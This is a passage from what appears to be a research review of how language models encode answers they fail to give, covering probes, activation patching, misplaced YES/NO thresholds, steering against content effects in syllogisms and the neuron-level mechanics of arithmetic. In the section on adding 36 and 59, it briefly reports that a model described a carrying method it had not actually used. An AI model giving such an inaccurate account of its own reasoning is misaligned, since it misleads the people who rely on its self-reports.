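routing efficiency = I(value; answer) / I(value; hidden state)

Here I is mutual information. They take low efficiency to mean that the model has the value but doesn't use it. But the prompt states the value and the final hidden state almost surely identifies the prompt, so the denominator is always at its maximum and the measure depends only on the answers. Using usable information instead of mutual information would avoid this problem.

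The team patched activations between pairs of prompts to find where the answer goes wrong. Both prompts in a pair had the same keys and values, but one had random filler and the other had filler that repeated the competitor. Copying the output of a late attention layer from the random-filler run into the other run restored up to 18% of the margin the right value had lost in Qwen, 23% in Llama and 36% in Gemma.

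The patching results don't support Karim and colleagues' further conclusion that late MLPs corrupt the answer. Copying the last MLP's output from the successful run into the failing one worsened the right value's margin by about a fifth in Qwen and Gemma, so that output was less favourable to the right value in the successful run. The last MLP may simply weaken whichever answer is ahead. In Llama, the same copy slightly improved the margin. Removing one attention head from Gemma-2-2B raised the right value's margin by 0.51 logits, which is more direct evidence of interference, but they don't report whether this corrected any answers.

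Repeating the right value had a much larger effect. With 1,024 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 prompts correctly, but it answered 399 correctly when the researchers restated the correct value every 128 tokens. This shows that the model can do the task when the value is nearby, but restating the value doesn't repair the readout, because the researchers had to supply the answer again. Their code also included versions that restated a wrong or irrelevant value, to check that the content mattered and not just the format, but they report results only for the correct value. In a harder task, where a key changed value and the model had to give the first one, restating the value raised Llama's accuracy with 2,048 filler tokens only from 0% to 0.3%.

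### A count that no layer shows

Probes sometimes find no sign of the count. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B read about 4,000 simulated sessions on a website where three failed logins permanently lock an account. Logging out resets the failure count to zero. The third failure produces the same error message as the first two, so detecting the lock requires counting failures. The experiment used linear probes to predict the session's current state, one of six, from the model's hidden states.

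The probe at layer 18 was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier given only the text. Some sessions contained the same events in a different order and ended in different states. On these, the probe scored 80.8%, while no method that ignored order could score above 60.4%. The same probes did much worse on an untrained network. A control with meaningless labels based on the sessions' wording showed that high scores in early layers came partly from memorised templates. The researchers therefore used layer 18, although layer 4 had the highest accuracy.

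So the hidden states contained information about the order of events, but not about whether there had been two failures or three. When it only had to distinguish "two failures" from "locked", the probe scored 50.8% on the sessions where order mattered, and no layer did meaningfully better than chance. Stating the three-failure rule in the prompt raised the score only to 56%.

The probe's mistakes may reflect a pattern in its training data rather than a false belief in the model. Immediately after a second failure, the probe identified the state correctly 82% of the time. After five to eight uneventful turns, this fell to 10%, and it mostly predicted "locked" instead. Locked accounts stay locked, so long uneventful stretches may have been more common in locked sessions, and the probe could have learned that pattern. When the probe was wrong, its confidence was still typically 79% to 93%, so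 high confidence did not show that it was right.

To test whether the model had a wrong count or no count, the researchers trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and compared them on the cases that the original probe got wrong. If the model had counted three failures when there were only two, both probes should usually output "locked". If it had no count, each probe's answer would depend on accidents in its own training data, and they would often disagree. They agreed in only 34% of these cases, which suggests that the original probe's errors also came from such accidents rather than from a wrong count.

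Training on half the data also makes probes less stable, so some of the disagreement could occur even if the model had a definite wrong count. A nonlinear probe might also find a count that these linear ones missed. Because the model only read the sessions, the experiment doesn't show whether it would have tried to log in to a locked account.

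## Judging whether a conclusion follows

Datta and colleagues found that a probe could read a letter count that the model got wrong, but they didn't test whether the model's logits already ranked the right count higher. Villuri and colleagues ran such a test on a task with only two possible answers. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, although half of the conclusions didn't follow.

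### Building the false conclusions

The questions use 30 proof patterns of 8 to 16 steps, each applied to 20 topics, which gives 600 sets of premises. The team paired each set with a true conclusion and a false one that differs from it by a single change of meaning. In 527 cases the change reverses a statement, for instance by adding "not", and in 46 it replaces one thing with another from the premises. In the other 27 it swaps two parts. For example, "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" becomes a claim that the module builds and the application is tested.

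A language model wrote these false conclusions, so their style might have revealed that they were false. The team therefore made another 503 using fixed rules, such as changing "some" to "all". Qwen answered YES to all of those too.

A linear probe on Qwen's hidden states separated the 600 true conclusions from the 600 false ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The probe scored at least 0.90 on each of the 30 proof patterns when trained on the other 29.

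Text alone could explain part of this result. Counting the words that a conclusion shares with its premises gave an AUROC of 0.759, and a classifier on vectors from a separate text-representation model gave 0.642. When the premises were removed from Qwen's input, a new probe trained on the hidden states still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. It scored 0.933 on negated conclusions, so a sentence with an added "not" often looks wrong whatever the premises are.

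Plausibility helps much less when the false conclusion is a grammatical sentence made of the same words as the true one. On conclusions that swapped who did what, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This is good evidence that the hidden states encode whether a conclusion follows, though there were only 46 such conclusions. Most of the main test consisted of reversed statements, so the 0.964 overstates how much logic the probe detects.

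### A threshold in the wrong place

Qwen's logits contained most of the same information. The YES logit minus the NO logit had an AUROC of 0.887, without a probe or any training. As in the toy model's miscalibrated case, the answers were useless because this margin was above zero on every question, so Qwen always answered YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If the margins followed a normal distribution, only about two in a million would produce a NO.

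Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% by moving the threshold. They chose the best threshold on 29 proof patterns, which was always close to 2.93 logits, and applied it to the 30th. Using the median margin as the threshold also gave 81%, and this requires no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are true. A single threshold contains no information about which conclusions are valid, so the information behind the extra right answers must have come from the model.

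Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 82%. They also partly reordered the margins (the rank correlation between old and new was 0.79), but the new ranking was hardly better, with AUROC rising only from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy to 90%. No threshold on the original margins is likely to reach that, so the written steps probably added computation.

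The right threshold depends on the prompt. The team tested 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, using five models from three families. Accuracy was lower when the average margin was further from zero (rank correlation −0.93). A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, but 63% to 75% on phrasings whose offsets differed by about two standard deviations.

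Instruction tuning didn't create the problem. The base version of the same model, tested with a prompt in completion format, also answered YES almost every time. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.91 but averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The 4-billion-parameter base model had a well-placed threshold and scored 91%, so next-token training alone can produce either a well-placed threshold or a badly placed one.

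### Larger models and other answer formats

Larger models in the same family had little hidden information left to recover:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Right, only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Right, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

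The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free responses because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Reading its logits directly avoids that failure. The probe still did slightly better than the margin in both models. On the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong, a probe trained on other proof patterns was right 63% of the time.

A threshold can't fix every error in the output. When the prompt told the 4B model to answer B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't, the margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with the options in one order. The margin ranked nearly every case backwards, so the model separated conclusions that followed from those that didn't almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them.

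In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) give a plausible account of how this could happen. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B as the models read multiple-choice questions. The probes could read the position of the winning option just after the last option, but could read its letter only later, near the place where the model answers. When they reassigned the letters without retraining the probes, the early signal still followed the option's content and the late one followed its letter. A model can therefore choose the right content and then fail to connect it to the right letter.

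### A maze and a writing task

Some false conclusions in the logic task looked implausible, so Villuri and colleagues built a second task in which no false conclusion could look implausible. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes moves such as "3 units left", and the model judges whether a statement of the ant's final position is true. Each false position is the true endpoint of another ant that took the same number of steps. A probe given only the stated position scored exactly 0.500.

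Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe had 0.58, so the test found almost no hidden verdict. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had 0.59 and the probe had 0.70. This gap is larger than in the logic task, but both scores are much lower.

The result on long paths doesn't show that the model failed to compute the ant's position. The probe predicted whether the stated position was correct, which requires comparing it with the computed one. If the hidden state contained both positions but the model never compared them, a linear probe could fail to detect whether they matched, just as it can't detect whether two numbers have the same sign. A probe trained to predict the ant's position would test this.

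When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, visible features of the answers rivalled the probes, mainly because wrong answers were often fragments or unfinished. When two strong language models graded the answers, these features had an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4B model under the strict standard, compared with 0.818 for a hidden-state probe. Grading by keywords instead made the probe look nearly as good as the visible features, at 0.856 against 0.870. Keyword grades depend on an answer's wording, so a probe can predict them by detecting wording.

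### Causal questions that contradict common sense

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report a much larger gap, which doesn't shrink as models grow. They used 80 questions from CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning, in which the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense. One question describes a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered 35% to 53% of them correctly. A linear probe trained only on questions that agree with common sense was right on 97% to 100% of the ones that contradict it.

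Ding and Zhang trained the probe on pairs of questions about the same story, one asking whether X causes Y and the other whether Y causes X. A probe could separate these partly by the form of the question, a confound they acknowledge. The results at early layers add to this doubt. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe at layer 4 was already 98.8% accurate on the common-sense questions, but only 51% to 56% accurate when they applied it to another causal benchmark. Accuracy on that benchmark reached 84% to 91% at layer 24, but they picked that layer after seeing the transfer results. At layer 16, which they used for other tests, accuracy on the benchmark was 51% to 61%.

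Their wording controls are better designed. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe accepted all 20 true causal links when the prompt contained no causal verbs, and rejected all 20 false ones when the prompt contained the claim "a causes b" but also evidence against it. They then wrote 24 questions of each of six kinds to separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. The probe was right on all 144, which is evidence that it can detect more than causal vocabulary. But the model also answered all 144 correctly, so these questions showed no gap between the information in its hidden states and its output.

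The interventions also don't settle whether models contain the information for tasks they fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, shifting the hidden state along the causal direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Copying the whole hidden state from a correctly answered common-sense question fixed 24 of 42 wrong answers, compared with 13 when the copied state came from a random question. But the copied state was the last token's state at the last layer, which by itself determines the next token. Copying it therefore replaced the wrong answer with the other question's answer, so the result is not evidence of what the original hidden state contained.

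### Could this be a threshold error too?

Of the nine models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered Yes to all 80 questions, and Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B did so at least 92% of the time. Ding and Zhang use the Yes and No probabilities to score each answer as right or wrong, but don't report how well the margin between them ranks the cases. These four models may therefore have the same fault as Qwen3-0.6B in the logic task.

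A threshold error explains the other models less well. Qwen2.5-7B answered Yes to 70% of the questions, and its accuracy averaged over Yes and No cases was 51%. If its margins had followed a normal distribution and ranked the cases as well as Qwen3-0.6B's did, the same share of Yes answers would have given an accuracy of about 74%. Qwen2.5-0.5B did worse than guessing, which suggests that common sense led it to wrong answers instead of merely shifting all its answers towards Yes.

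The further tests can't separate these explanations, because the right answer was always the first option. When asked to pick between A and B, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right causal direction in nearly every case, but so would a model that always picks A. On another version of the question, where Yes was always right, worked examples with reasoning raised its share of Yes answers from 11% to 79%, but the examples may only have made the model more likely to say Yes.

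When Ding and Zhang tried to recalibrate the model's probabilities, a single threshold separated the calibration cases perfectly. They dismissed this as an artefact, though it may be a sign that the model's threshold was misplaced. The separation is trivial if every right answer was Yes, but if the cases included both true and false links, the logits already contained the answer. Ding and Zhang have released the probabilities for each question, so anyone could check this by computing the AUROC of the margin on the paired questions.

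Even a probe with a clean label may detect something that doesn't determine the model's answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the corrupted context with an AUROC above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

### Syllogisms whose content conflicts with their logic

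Language models also tend to confuse whether a conclusion is true with whether it follows from the premises, an error known as the content effect. For example, they tend to accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", which is invalid but has a true conclusion. They tend to reject "All things with fins live in the desert; dolphins have fins; therefore dolphins live in the desert", even though the false conclusion follows from the premises.

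A single threshold can't correct this. Suppose the margin is v + 2p, where v is 1 for valid arguments and −1 for invalid ones, and p is 1 for plausible conclusions and −1 for implausible ones:

| Argument | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 3 | YES |
| Valid, implausible | −1 | NO (wrong) |
| Invalid, plausible | 1 | YES (wrong) |
| Invalid, implausible | −3 | NO |

The best threshold gets three of the four right. Removing the contribution of plausibility leaves margins of 1 and −1, so a threshold between them gets all four right.

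Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of a syllogism's content on the model's reasoning by steering. They paired each syllogism with an abstract version, such as "All X need Y". For several middle layers, they trained a small network, called an Abstractor, to turn the hidden state for the ordinary syllogism into one like those for abstract syllogisms. At test time, the model processes the syllogism twice. The first pass is used to produce the Abstractor's prediction, which the method blends into the model's hidden states during the second.

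Their score multiplies accuracy by one minus the content effect. A model that is right on 90% of cases where logic and plausibility agree and 70% where they conflict has an accuracy of 80% and scores 80 × (1 − 0.2) = 64. On English syllogisms, three models scored as follows:

| Model | Unsteered | Steering | Fine-tuning | Written working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
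| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 94.8 | 88.1 | 34.3 |

Steering clearly beat written-out reasoning in all three models, but it beat fine-tuning only in Mistral. The comparison between methods used one of three test splits, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

Written working may also have done badly because the prompt asked for only a few sentences. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) found that written working raised accuracy on a similar set of syllogisms from 82% to 95% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 87% to 97% in Qwen3-14B. These models are larger, but the result shows that written working can overcome most of the content effect.

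### What the steering method learned from labels

Maraia and colleagues conclude that the content effect is a failure of control, meaning that the model has the logic but doesn't apply it. Their evidence is weaker than the gains suggest, because the Abstractors were trained using the correct answers. Training pulled each prediction towards an abstract syllogism with the same validity and pushed it away from one with the opposite validity, using only abstract examples that the model had judged correctly. For Qwen2.5-7B, the method uses five Abstractors with about 8.7 million weights each, which is enough to learn to classify the syllogisms and encode the result in the hidden states.

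The results suggest that the Abstractors do some of this. If steering only removed the distracting content, a model should do about as well on ordinary syllogisms with steering as it does on abstract ones without it. In English, all six models did 4% to 17% better than that. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, judged 83% of abstract syllogisms correctly without steering and about 96% of ordinary ones with it.

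The data may have made classification easy. The syllogisms follow 24 logical forms, and the team balanced its test splits by validity without holding out whole forms, so an Abstractor could learn which forms are valid and recognise them with different nouns. It would still need hidden states that encode the form. These states contain more than English wording, since the steering also worked in languages absent from its training. But a model can encode an argument's form without having worked out whether the argument is valid. Holding out whole forms, as Villuri and colleagues did with their proof patterns, would help to show whether the model had worked out validity or only encoded the form.

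Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) show the role of labels more openly in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding a fixed vector made the model more accurate on invalid arguments and less accurate on valid ones, and subtracting it did the reverse, much as moving a decision threshold would. No fixed strength improved the overall result. They then compared each new argument's hidden state with those of labelled training examples, and steered towards "valid" or "invalid" according to the majority label of its nearest neighbours. Accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. Because the neighbours' labels supply the verdict, the gain shows that validity can be decoded from the hidden state, but not that the model would have reached that verdict itself.

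Bertolazzi and colleagues avoid most of this problem. They took the average hidden state on questions about validity, subtracted the average on questions about plausibility, and added the difference to the hidden state for every argument. The vector uses no validity labels, although choosing its layer and strength leaves a small role for labelled data. Because the vector is the same for every argument, it can't carry information about which ones are valid. In Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced the content effect from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. In Qwen3-14B, they report a rise in accuracy from 86.5% to 96.7%, which would be strong evidence that the model already had the means to judge validity. But they report the same accuracy when that model writes out its working, so the figure may be a copying error.

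They attribute the content effect to an overlap between the directions for validity and plausibility, whose cosine similarity was 0.48 to 0.64 (identical directions would score 1). Part of this overlap comes from how they built the validity direction, which separates arguments the model judged valid from those it judged invalid. Those judgements already depended on plausibility. The steering result is better evidence because steering changes the model's answers.

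Steering can leave most of a model's errors uncorrected even when a probe does very well. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Qwen2.5-7B to identify patients who needed urgent care. A probe separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model missed 79 of the 144 urgent ones. The best steering vector corrected 19 of those 79 (24%) and made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

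The probe may have been able to score well by detecting whether a physician wrote the text. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so detecting authorship alone would give an AUROC of about 0.83. Some of the apparent gap between what the model encodes and what it answers may therefore reflect writing style, which steering could not turn into a medical judgement.

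## Adding numbers with partial rules

The studies of logic and syllogisms tested whether a hidden state contains the right verdict. For small sums, researchers can also trace how a model gets from the question to the answer, sometimes neuron by neuron. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) conclude that models combine many heuristics rather than memorising sums or following a general procedure. Each heuristic narrows down the answer without determining it. A model that gives a wrong sum may therefore have computed only part of the correct answer.

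### Finding the neurons behind an answer

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token. To find which parts of the model affect the answer, they replaced the output of one MLP or attention head at a time with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how far the probabilities moved from the first prompt's answer, 158, towards the second's, 38.

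Only a few attention heads had much effect. These heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Linear probes recovered the answer accurately only at that position and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

Each MLP contains thousands of neurons. A neuron has an activation a, which depends on the input, and a fixed output vector v. The MLP's output is the sum of a × v over all its neurons. Since the readout is linear, apart from a rescaling, each neuron directly adds this amount to the logit of a candidate answer c:

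a × (v · w꜀)

Here w꜀ is the readout's vector for c. Neurons can also act indirectly, by changing the input to later layers. When the team patched neurons one at a time, very few had a large effect. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

### What the rules do

The team plotted each neuron's activation for pairs of numbers up to 300 to find out what it responds to, and checked which answers its output vector promotes. One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Another responds to results that are divisible by 8, and the numbers it promotes most include 192, 384 and 288. Other neurons respond to a digit in a certain place or to two equal numbers. Some respond to only one of the numbers, for example when it leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. These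 neurons often provide information for later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

The team matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. The standard was fairly loose, because a neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most. There were also many possible ranges and remainders to match against, so some neurons probably follow their assigned rule only roughly.

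Removing neurons gave stronger evidence. Setting all the neurons for one rule to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and accuracy usually fell more on problems that the rule covers than on others. Several rules apply to each problem, so the remaining rules can often still produce the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when the team removed neurons for many of the rules that apply to a given problem. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

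Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the problems it got wrong, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the errors. But those neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. The team concludes that the rules fail mainly because they promote the right answer too weakly.

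That is close to restating that the model was wrong. A fuller explanation would also require measuring how much the same neurons promoted the wrong answer. The team trained and tested its probes only on problems the model got right, so the probe results don't show whether the right answer was still decodable when the model failed.

### Two pathways for 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, also adds by combining partial results. Researchers traced its calculation using features, which are units in a substitute network that imitates the model's MLPs and is easier to interpret. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. A parallel pathway finds the last digit, like a memorised table of one-digit sums. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of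 digits, which activates one for a sum ending in 5.

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than five is enough to choose between them. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The model doesn't need a separate step for carrying the 1, because the size pathway works with whole numbers.

With invented weights, the two pathways might contribute to the logits like this:

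| Candidate | Sum near 92 | Sum ends in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 92 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 95 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 105 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The two pathways select 95 only when their contributions are added together. If the last-digit contribution fell from 3 to 0.5, the model would answer 92. If the size estimate fell below 90, the model would answer 85, which has the right last digit but is ten too low.

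The same feature for 6 and 9 is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. When researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised whole sums. However, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used.

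### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe addition as a single algorithm in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix. On a circle with period T, the number a is at an angle of 360° × a/T, so all numbers with the same last digit are at the same point on the circle with period 10.

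Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, this gives:

Period 10: 216° + 324° = 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5

Period 100: 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, the position of 95

The second circle alone could identify any sum below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would change the answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar explanation of how a small model does clock arithmetic. A single circle gives high scores to the numbers next to the right answer, and combining several circles makes the answer precise.

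A simple scoring rule shows which mistakes to expect. Suppose each circle contributes the cosine of the angle between a candidate c and the true sum:

score(c) = sum over the four periods T of cos(360° × (c − 95)/T)

The right answer, 95, scores 4, while 94 scores only 1.12. But 85 and 105 both score 3.81, because they match 95 exactly on three circles and are close to it on the fourth. The most likely mistakes are therefore off by ten, as they would be if the size estimate in the two-pathway account were wrong.

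GPT-J makes this kind of mistake. It got 19.5% of sums of numbers below 100 wrong. Among the wrong answers that were numbers, 46% were ten too low and 28% were ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J was failing to carry a 1, but answers ten too low were not especially common on sums that need a carry. They suspect that the errors instead come from the step that turns the helix into logits. GPT-J's logits also favour smaller numbers, which may affect which of the close candidates it outputs, much as familiar wording does in ciphers.

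Patching showed that GPT-J uses the helix. Copying the first number's whole hidden state from one run into another raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. Copying only a fitted nine-component helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard nine-component summary of the hidden state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The evidence for the rotation is weaker, because Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. The helix for the sum explained less of the computation in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and Llama may also use other methods.

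### Two descriptions of the same neurons

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics. The two accounts overlap more than this division suggests. A neuron that follows a last-digit rule has a period of 10, and one that responds to even results has a period of 2. A neuron with a long period can look like one that follows a range rule when researchers test a limited set of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

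In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that fit both descriptions. These neurons make up about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, and their activations repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period together encode the sum's position on the corresponding circle. Zeroing all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 encode whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just those two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours. Each neuron follows a simple partial rule, but all 28 together do something close to the rotation that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed.

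The accounts still differ over how regular the rules are. "Algorithm" is a fair description if each circle works the same way for every number, but the method will have gaps if many neurons respond to only some of the cases they should cover, as Nikankin and colleagues found. All of these results are for short sums, mostly with single-token numbers. A model that processes numbers digit by digit, or multiplies long ones, also has to combine results across tokens.

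Feucht and colleagues also found cases where Llama-3.1-8B computed a correct sum but gave a wrong answer. To find the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. When they copied part of the layer-18 hidden state from questions like this into ordinary addition prompts, the model typically output the sum. The copied part distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September.

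For month questions that the model answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of these transfers still produced the right sum, which is 30 in this example. This is stronger evidence than a probe's prediction, because the model's own later layers turned the copied state into that sum. The team used training to choose which part of the state to copy, but it trained on months and addition separately, not on transfers between them. The hidden state may still have lacked the right month. The model has to subtract 24 from 30 to get June, so changing only the readout might not have corrected the answer.

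### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Comparing quantities with units also requires a model to combine partial results. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The right answer depends on the sign of this margin, in base-10 logarithms with lengths in metres:

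margin = (log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The margin is negative, so 1.2 m is larger. All the models became less accurate as the margin approached zero.

The team tested several explanations by using regression to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, these were the shares of the variation in that preference that each set of inputs explained:

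| Inputs to the regression | All comparisons | Margin within 0.2 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 69% | 2% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| Numbers and units separately, as thresholds | 71% | 8% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

In the example, 110 is the larger number and the metre is the larger unit. When the quantities are nearly equal, these two crude cues predict the model's preferences much better than the exact margin does. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that a combination of such cues explains the models' behaviour better than conversion to a common unit. Surface cues based on the first digit or the number of digits explained at most 19% of the variation in these close cases.

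However, the margin could never explain much in the close cases, because it barely varies there. A model could compute the exact margin and also have a small bias towards, say, quantities with larger numbers. The bias would have little effect on easy comparisons but would dominate the close ones, and this would produce much the same pattern of results.

The team then looked for parts of the hidden state that correspond to each explanation. They replaced one part with its value from a second question and another with its value from a third, then checked whether the answer changed as predicted. The predictions were most accurate when the two parts represented the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and less accurate when they represented the two quantities on a common scale.

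This is good evidence about how the models organise the comparison, but it doesn't show that the comparison is inexact. The predicted answer came from adding the two differences, which gives the exact margin, so a model that computed both differences precisely would always be right without converting either quantity. Sasaki and colleagues caution that their tests don't identify a unique mechanism, and that exact computation and heuristics may coexist in the same model.

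### An Othello board built from local rules

OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being shown the board. Linear probes on its hidden states can decode whether each square is empty and, if not, which player holds it. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, changed the hidden states along the probes' directions, and the model then almost always chose moves legal on the edited board. So the model uses the board state the probes decode. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board layout when trained on the game.

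Yet OthelloGPT may compute the board with many local rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) describes one that applies when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error. The researchers also found neurons that detect board patterns that make a move legal. Their best guess is that the model relies on a collection of independent rules, though they can't rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

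Some comments on that study question whether a set of simple local rules differs from an algorithm. A circuit that adds binary numbers in parallel is also a set of simple local operations, and it implements an algorithm. OthelloGPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay up to 60 moves one after another, and parallel rules may be close to the best it can do. One commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* offers one possible such description for flipped pieces, in which every rule has the same form and only the direction, the number of pieces and the final square vary.

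### Can a model have both information and heuristics?

"It has the information" and "it uses heuristics" are compatible explanations of a model's behaviour, because a hidden state can contain information that the model computed with heuristics. For example, OthelloGPT's board state can be decoded and affects its moves, even if local rules produced it.

But if partial rules produce an answer, the model may have only some of the information it needs. When GPT-J's answer is ten too low, the last digit is right but the size is wrong. Testing separate probes for the last digit and the approximate size on wrong answers could show where such errors arise. If the hidden state encoded both correctly, the model failed to combine them, and a correction near the output might be enough. If the size was already wrong in the hidden state, the model would have to redo that part of the calculation.

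## Multiplying long numbers

A few heuristics can be enough to add short numbers, but multiplying long numbers requires combining many more partial results, and an error in one can change digits several places away. Researchers have trained small models from scratch on multiplication to test whether next-token training teaches a model to compute these partial results.

### Why the middle digits are hardest

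The product of 48 and 73 is 3,504. Long multiplication finds it from right to left:

| Place | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 × 3 = 24 | 0 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 × 3 + 8 × 7 = 68 | 2 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 7 = 28 | 7 | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| Thousands | none | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The running sum for each place adds its digit products to the carry from the place before. The last digit of the sum goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. The hundreds place has only one digit product, 4 × 7, but the other products affect the hundreds digit through the carry. Changing 73 to 72 doesn't affect 4 × 7, but it lowers the hundreds digit from 5 to 4.

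When both numbers have four digits, the thousands digit of the answer depends directly on four products of single digits, and on six more through the carry. A model that writes the answer from right to left has access to the digits it has already written, but these don't determine the carry. A units digit of 4 could come from 24, which carries 2, or from 64, which carries 6. The true earlier digits that teacher forcing supplies therefore reveal little about the next digit, unlike the true earlier steps of a path through a graph.

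### Training with and without written steps

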